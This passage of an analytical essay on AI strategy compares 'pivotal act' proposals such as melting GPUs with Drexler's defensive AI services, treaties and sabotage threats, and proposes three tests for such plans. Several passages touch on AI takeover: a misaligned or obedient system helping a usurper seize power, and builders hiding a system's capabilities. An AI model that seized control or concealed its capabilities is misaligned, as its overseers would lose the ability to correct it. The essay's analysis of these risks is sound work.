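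Arbital's deck-of-cards analogy also illustrates the threshold for a pivotal act. Red aces represent superintelligences that turn out well, black aces represent ones that turn out badly, and the first ace drawn ends the game. A joker that kept every ace in the deck forever would be hugely significant, though not necessarily good. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, while one that raised it from 50 to 51 percent would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

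This judges each card separately, and small cards can add up. Suppose that 90 percent of the aces are black and that each safety measure turns one in twenty of the remaining black aces red. After *n* measures the black share is

0.9 × 0.95ⁿ

which falls below 10 percent at the 43rd measure. No single measure moves the share by more than 4.5 percentage points, yet together they do what the pivotal card does. Whether real safety measures combine like this is a factual question, and the definition can't settle it.

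Under Drexler's proposal, people would still sometimes build dangerous AI systems, but defenses would contain them, so a single dangerous system would no longer be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

### Decisive effects and decisive acts

If an AI-stable world lasted, its effect would make it pivotal. An older version of the Arbital page partly supports this. It listed preventing all hostile superintelligences as clearly pivotal, and a world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case. Drexler's finished system resembles the borderline case, with much better equipment and perhaps without the world government.

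Drexler's 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute describes preparation that could take many steps and involve many actors. This preparation would not require anyone to build an AGI agent, let alone align one. "Pivotal act" commonly means that one actor uses an AGI to stop everybody else, so by that standard the proposal need not be a pivotal act.

Both sides switch between these two senses in their arguments. *AGI Ruin* still does so in the edition on MIRI's website, which now has "pivotal use" in place of "pivotal act". It begins with an effect, preventing other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world, and concludes that developers must align an AI that can do "some single very large thing", which is one route to that effect. Several hundred medium-sized things could also produce the effect, and Yudkowsky needs his forecasts about time and governments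 to rule those out.

Drexler makes the opposite slip. He objects that an AI taking control of the world would provoke powerful opponents, then writes that physical security can be achieved "while avoiding these problems". A gradual route with many participants might avoid them. But the finished services are supposed to work "regardless of the preferences of unaligned or hostile actors", and a government that dislikes the arrangement could easily be one of those actors. It would be objecting to what the services do, so a gentler way of introducing them wouldn't answer its objection.

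Critch carefully separates an outcome from the process for reaching it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he asks readers to assume that the "immune system" he describes would work, so that he can compare ways of building it. This assumption is legitimate, but a process can look safer than an act simply because nobody has checked that it reaches the same outcome.

Delay causes similar confusion. Raemon objected to people who used "pivotal act" for anything that holds back AGI for a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay can qualify if it comes with a way to turn the extra time into a good outcome. A six-year delay is enough if some other plan is certain to succeed as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives. Otherwise the delay has to last as long as people turn out to need. Of the cases in the table, sabotage most clearly lacks a plan for using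 the time, since it keeps one state from winning but leaves open who solves alignment in the meantime. Hendrycks and colleagues try to supply one by proposing slow, supervised development.

### Whether anyone should use the term

One critic who commented on Raemon's post wanted people to stop using the term "pivotal act" because it draws a sharp line through a continuous range of actions and encourages people to think up heroic ones. The critic called it a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is actually harder. For example, destroying the world's GPUs with nanomachines is a clearer goal than reducing the risk from AI, but it is much more difficult than many of the things that might reduce that risk.

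The critic challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years, and compared AI with a nuclear power plant. Plants get most of their safety from many layers of protection that keep failures from spreading, even though armed police could in principle have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down safely. The critic also hoped that commercial pressure would encourage developers to align their systems, because they may find that well-aligned systems perform better, but didn't claim that this would be sufficient.

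Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that AGI is something new, and that you can't tell from a rule of thumb about complex systems where it will fail. He sees no natural force that would keep AGI's impact low, and no smooth process that leads from 2022 to a good future unless somebody deliberately takes major action. He thinks the simplified version of the problem only looks harder because people can see difficulties in a concrete plan that they would miss in a vague one.

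The historical challenge to the pivotal act argument is weaker than it sounds. Bacteria began filling the air with oxygen more than two billion years ago, and human intelligence has remade the planet since. Nobody planned either change, so history does suggest that decisive effects seldom come from decisive acts. But it gives no reason to think that leaving things to smooth processes is safe. The oxygen probably poisoned much of the life that existed then, and many large animals did not survive the arrival of humans.

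Smallpox eradication is a better guide to what people can do on purpose. The World Health Organization intensified its campaign in 1967, with support from both the United States and the Soviet Union, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. No single vaccination was decisive, which supports the critic's view of the route. But the campaign had a definite end point, and its organizers knew what they had to do to reach it, which supports Bensinger's view that a concrete goal is needed. The campaign also shows how favorable the conditions have to be, because the virus could not plan a way around the vaccine and no company was selling improved versions of the virus.

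Raemon took a middle position that seems right. People who dislike the idea of a pivotal act can avoid the term, but they shouldn't weaken its meaning, because it raises the useful question of whether a plan would end the acute risk period. Many plans that sound helpful would not, even combined. The critic agreed that it was worth asking what safe end a plan implies. Another commenter suggested that the problem was the catchy phrase, and that something like "gigayear benefit" would have been harder to misuse.

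### Trading technical ability for political ability

A reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* proposed a more useful way to compare the cases, as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone with unlimited technical ability could build an aligned computer the size of Jupiter without anyone's permission. At the other extreme, if Xi Jinping cured aging and led the Chinese Communist Party to rule the world, he could decide what happened to AI without any special technology. The reader considered both extremes absurd and expected any realistic plan to need some of each ability. Critch liked the idea and added that technical ability mostly helps people act alone, while political ability helps them respect other people's consent.

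Melting the chips is closest to the technical end. The Oversight Committee needs an AI that is nearly as capable, but it also has a president, a law for taking over companies' computers and enough support to use that law. Threats of sabotage need only existing weapons and a few governments willing to threaten each other, which is much easier than getting them to agree. Critch's shutdown system relies mainly on politics, although building the missing detector is a technical problem. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted is close to the political end, because inspectors could enforce it without any powerful AI if nearly every major government cooperated.

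Software repair and Christiano's many aligned systems need relatively little of either ability. They avoid the trade-off because neither has to end the acute risk period. A proposal that claims to end that period with little of either ability has therefore probably left out a step.

Drexler's proposal is unusual in needing a great deal of both, since the defenders need superintelligent services and the consent of rival states. His best defense is that the technology could help to produce the consent, through the abundance he described in 2018. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a summary of his newsletter, adds that abundance would make fighting over shares hardly worthwhile. Suppose that two powers each hold half of an economy that grows a thousandfold. Drexler assumes that utility is logarithmic, so that each doubling of wealth is worth the same. Then

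keeping half: ln(500 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 6.9

taking 90 percent: ln(900 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 7.5

Even if a power that failed would lose only the gains from growth, it should try for 90 percent only if its chance of success were above 6.9 ÷ 7.5, or about 92 percent. Few leaders could honestly claim such odds. But the calculation counts wealth only as something to enjoy, and a state left with 10 percent would also have to live beside one with nine times its resources. Drexler accepts that abundance addresses motivation but does not solve the problem of security, so he also wants inspection and working defenses.

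Political ability can also rise suddenly. The reader who proposed the trade-off thought that a shock like Covid can change governments' priorities without making them any smarter, and that people with a plan and supplies ready can then move much faster. Drexler now relies on a similar idea, a "late pivot" to defense that requires no agreement today. Analysts would work out the options while their governments kept competing, and leaders could adopt one when the old policy became untenable.

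This makes the politics more believable but the route less gradual. Drexler envisions a rapid, coordinated deployment of defensive systems "at scales that make offense pointless". If governments installed a worldwide system quickly, in a crisis, from plans that a few analysts wrote, they would lose most of the chances to correct mistakes that made the gradual version attractive. The deployment would be much like a pivotal act, except that several parties would carry it out.

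### Three tests for a new proposal

Labels such as "service", "shield" and "process" reveal little about a plan. Three tests do better.

**Is there a step after which opponents can no longer stop the plan or withdraw from it?** The step can be ordinary. In *AI 2027* it is a change of chips, and for an open-weight model it is the upload of its weights. A plan with such a step needs its safeguards in place beforehand, and the people who control that step matter more than everyone who contributed to the earlier ones.

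A plan has to ensure that the system couldn't take over, whether because someone misused it or because it turned out to be misaligned. A perfectly obedient system can still help a usurper seize power, and honest operators may lose control of a misaligned one. The reader who proposed the trade-off recommended treating a dangerous AI like a phone app, which should have as few permissions as its job allows. For a security service, this means asking what it could do with all its permissions, including those its designers expect it to use only in emergencies.

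**Does the plan still work if one major state refuses?** The reason matters as much as the answer. Air filters work in one country even if its neighbors refuse them. Melting the chips also works despite a refusal, but only because the machines would destroy that state's chips without its consent. A treaty may fail if a nuclear power stays out. That is a serious weakness, but it also means that nobody has the power to override that country.

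The cost of a refusal can be large even when everyone else cooperates fully. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent a year and that one state accounts for a fifth of it. If defenses eliminated the risk from everybody else, 2 percent a year would remain, and over thirty years the chance of catastrophe would be

1 − e^(−0.02 × 30) ≈ 45 percent

This applies to defenses that restrain attackers. Defenses that protect the targets still work against an attack from the refusing state, so builders who start with these will need to coerce fewer people later.

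A plan is a pivotal act in the usual sense if one actor controls an irreversible step and carries it out despite others' refusal, using a system able to take over. Plans that meet only some of these conditions need a more exact description than "service" or "pivotal act".

### Applying the tests to Drexler's four steps

The design contests mostly don't amount to a pivotal act. They need no other state's cooperation, and governments can still object afterward because nobody has installed anything. The exception would be a leak of the catalog of attacks, because nobody could undo it.

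How well advance deployment does on the three tests depends on the equipment. Secure software and clean air pass all three fairly well. The heavily resourced security services fail the second if one organization owns them all, because at some point during construction opponents would lose the ability to stop it. They might not know when that happened, since the builders would have good reason to hide how capable the system was. Dividing ownership among several organizations would help, provided that each could still resist the others.

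A refusal matters most for surveillance. If a major state keeps inspectors out, the defenders can't usefully estimate the most harm it could do. They can then assume the worst, accept a gap large enough to hide a weapons program, or force their way in.

In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), Drexler hopes to avoid that choice by making a joint defense attractive. The defenders would deploy large numbers of weapons with precise built-in constraints that other states could verify. He would also apply pressure, and he borrows a distinction from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, between warning a rival of what will happen anyway and threatening to punish it. "If we all keep racing, we may all lose control" is a warning, while "Admit our inspectors or we will disable your laboratories" is a threat, even if diplomats call it something else.

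There is a similar dispute about sabotage. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues called threats to sabotage a superintelligence project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that they had mistaken self-defense for aggression, since a bid for dominance can itself count as an act of war. Both sides may be right, because self-defense can involve coercion. The tests are useful partly because people can apply them without agreeing on who the aggressor is.

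The last step, acting physically against the threats that surveillance finds, has the worst results. A system that can disable any dangerous laboratory on Earth can also disable the laboratories, and probably the armies, of people who object to it. A reader of Critch's essay suggested a milder rule, under which a leading AI would shut down another AI only after the other had actively tried to harm many people. This would violate fewer norms than shutting down every rival in advance, but it would be too late against an attack that succeeds at once. Drexler wants his services to stop threats before they cause serious harm.

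The two proposals therefore converge at the surveillance step if a major state refuses inspection and a builder with superior force imposes it anyway. The builder needs the physical measures to back up the inspectors, so the last two steps happen together.

If every major state accepts inspection and keeps a real share of control, building a defensive service remains a different route from a pivotal act, although the finished system would have a comparably decisive effect. For example, each government could operate the physical measures on its own territory while the others watched. No government could then use the system to conquer another. But this arrangement would rely on each government to act against dangerous projects at home, including its own, and the others would have to decide what to do when one didn't.
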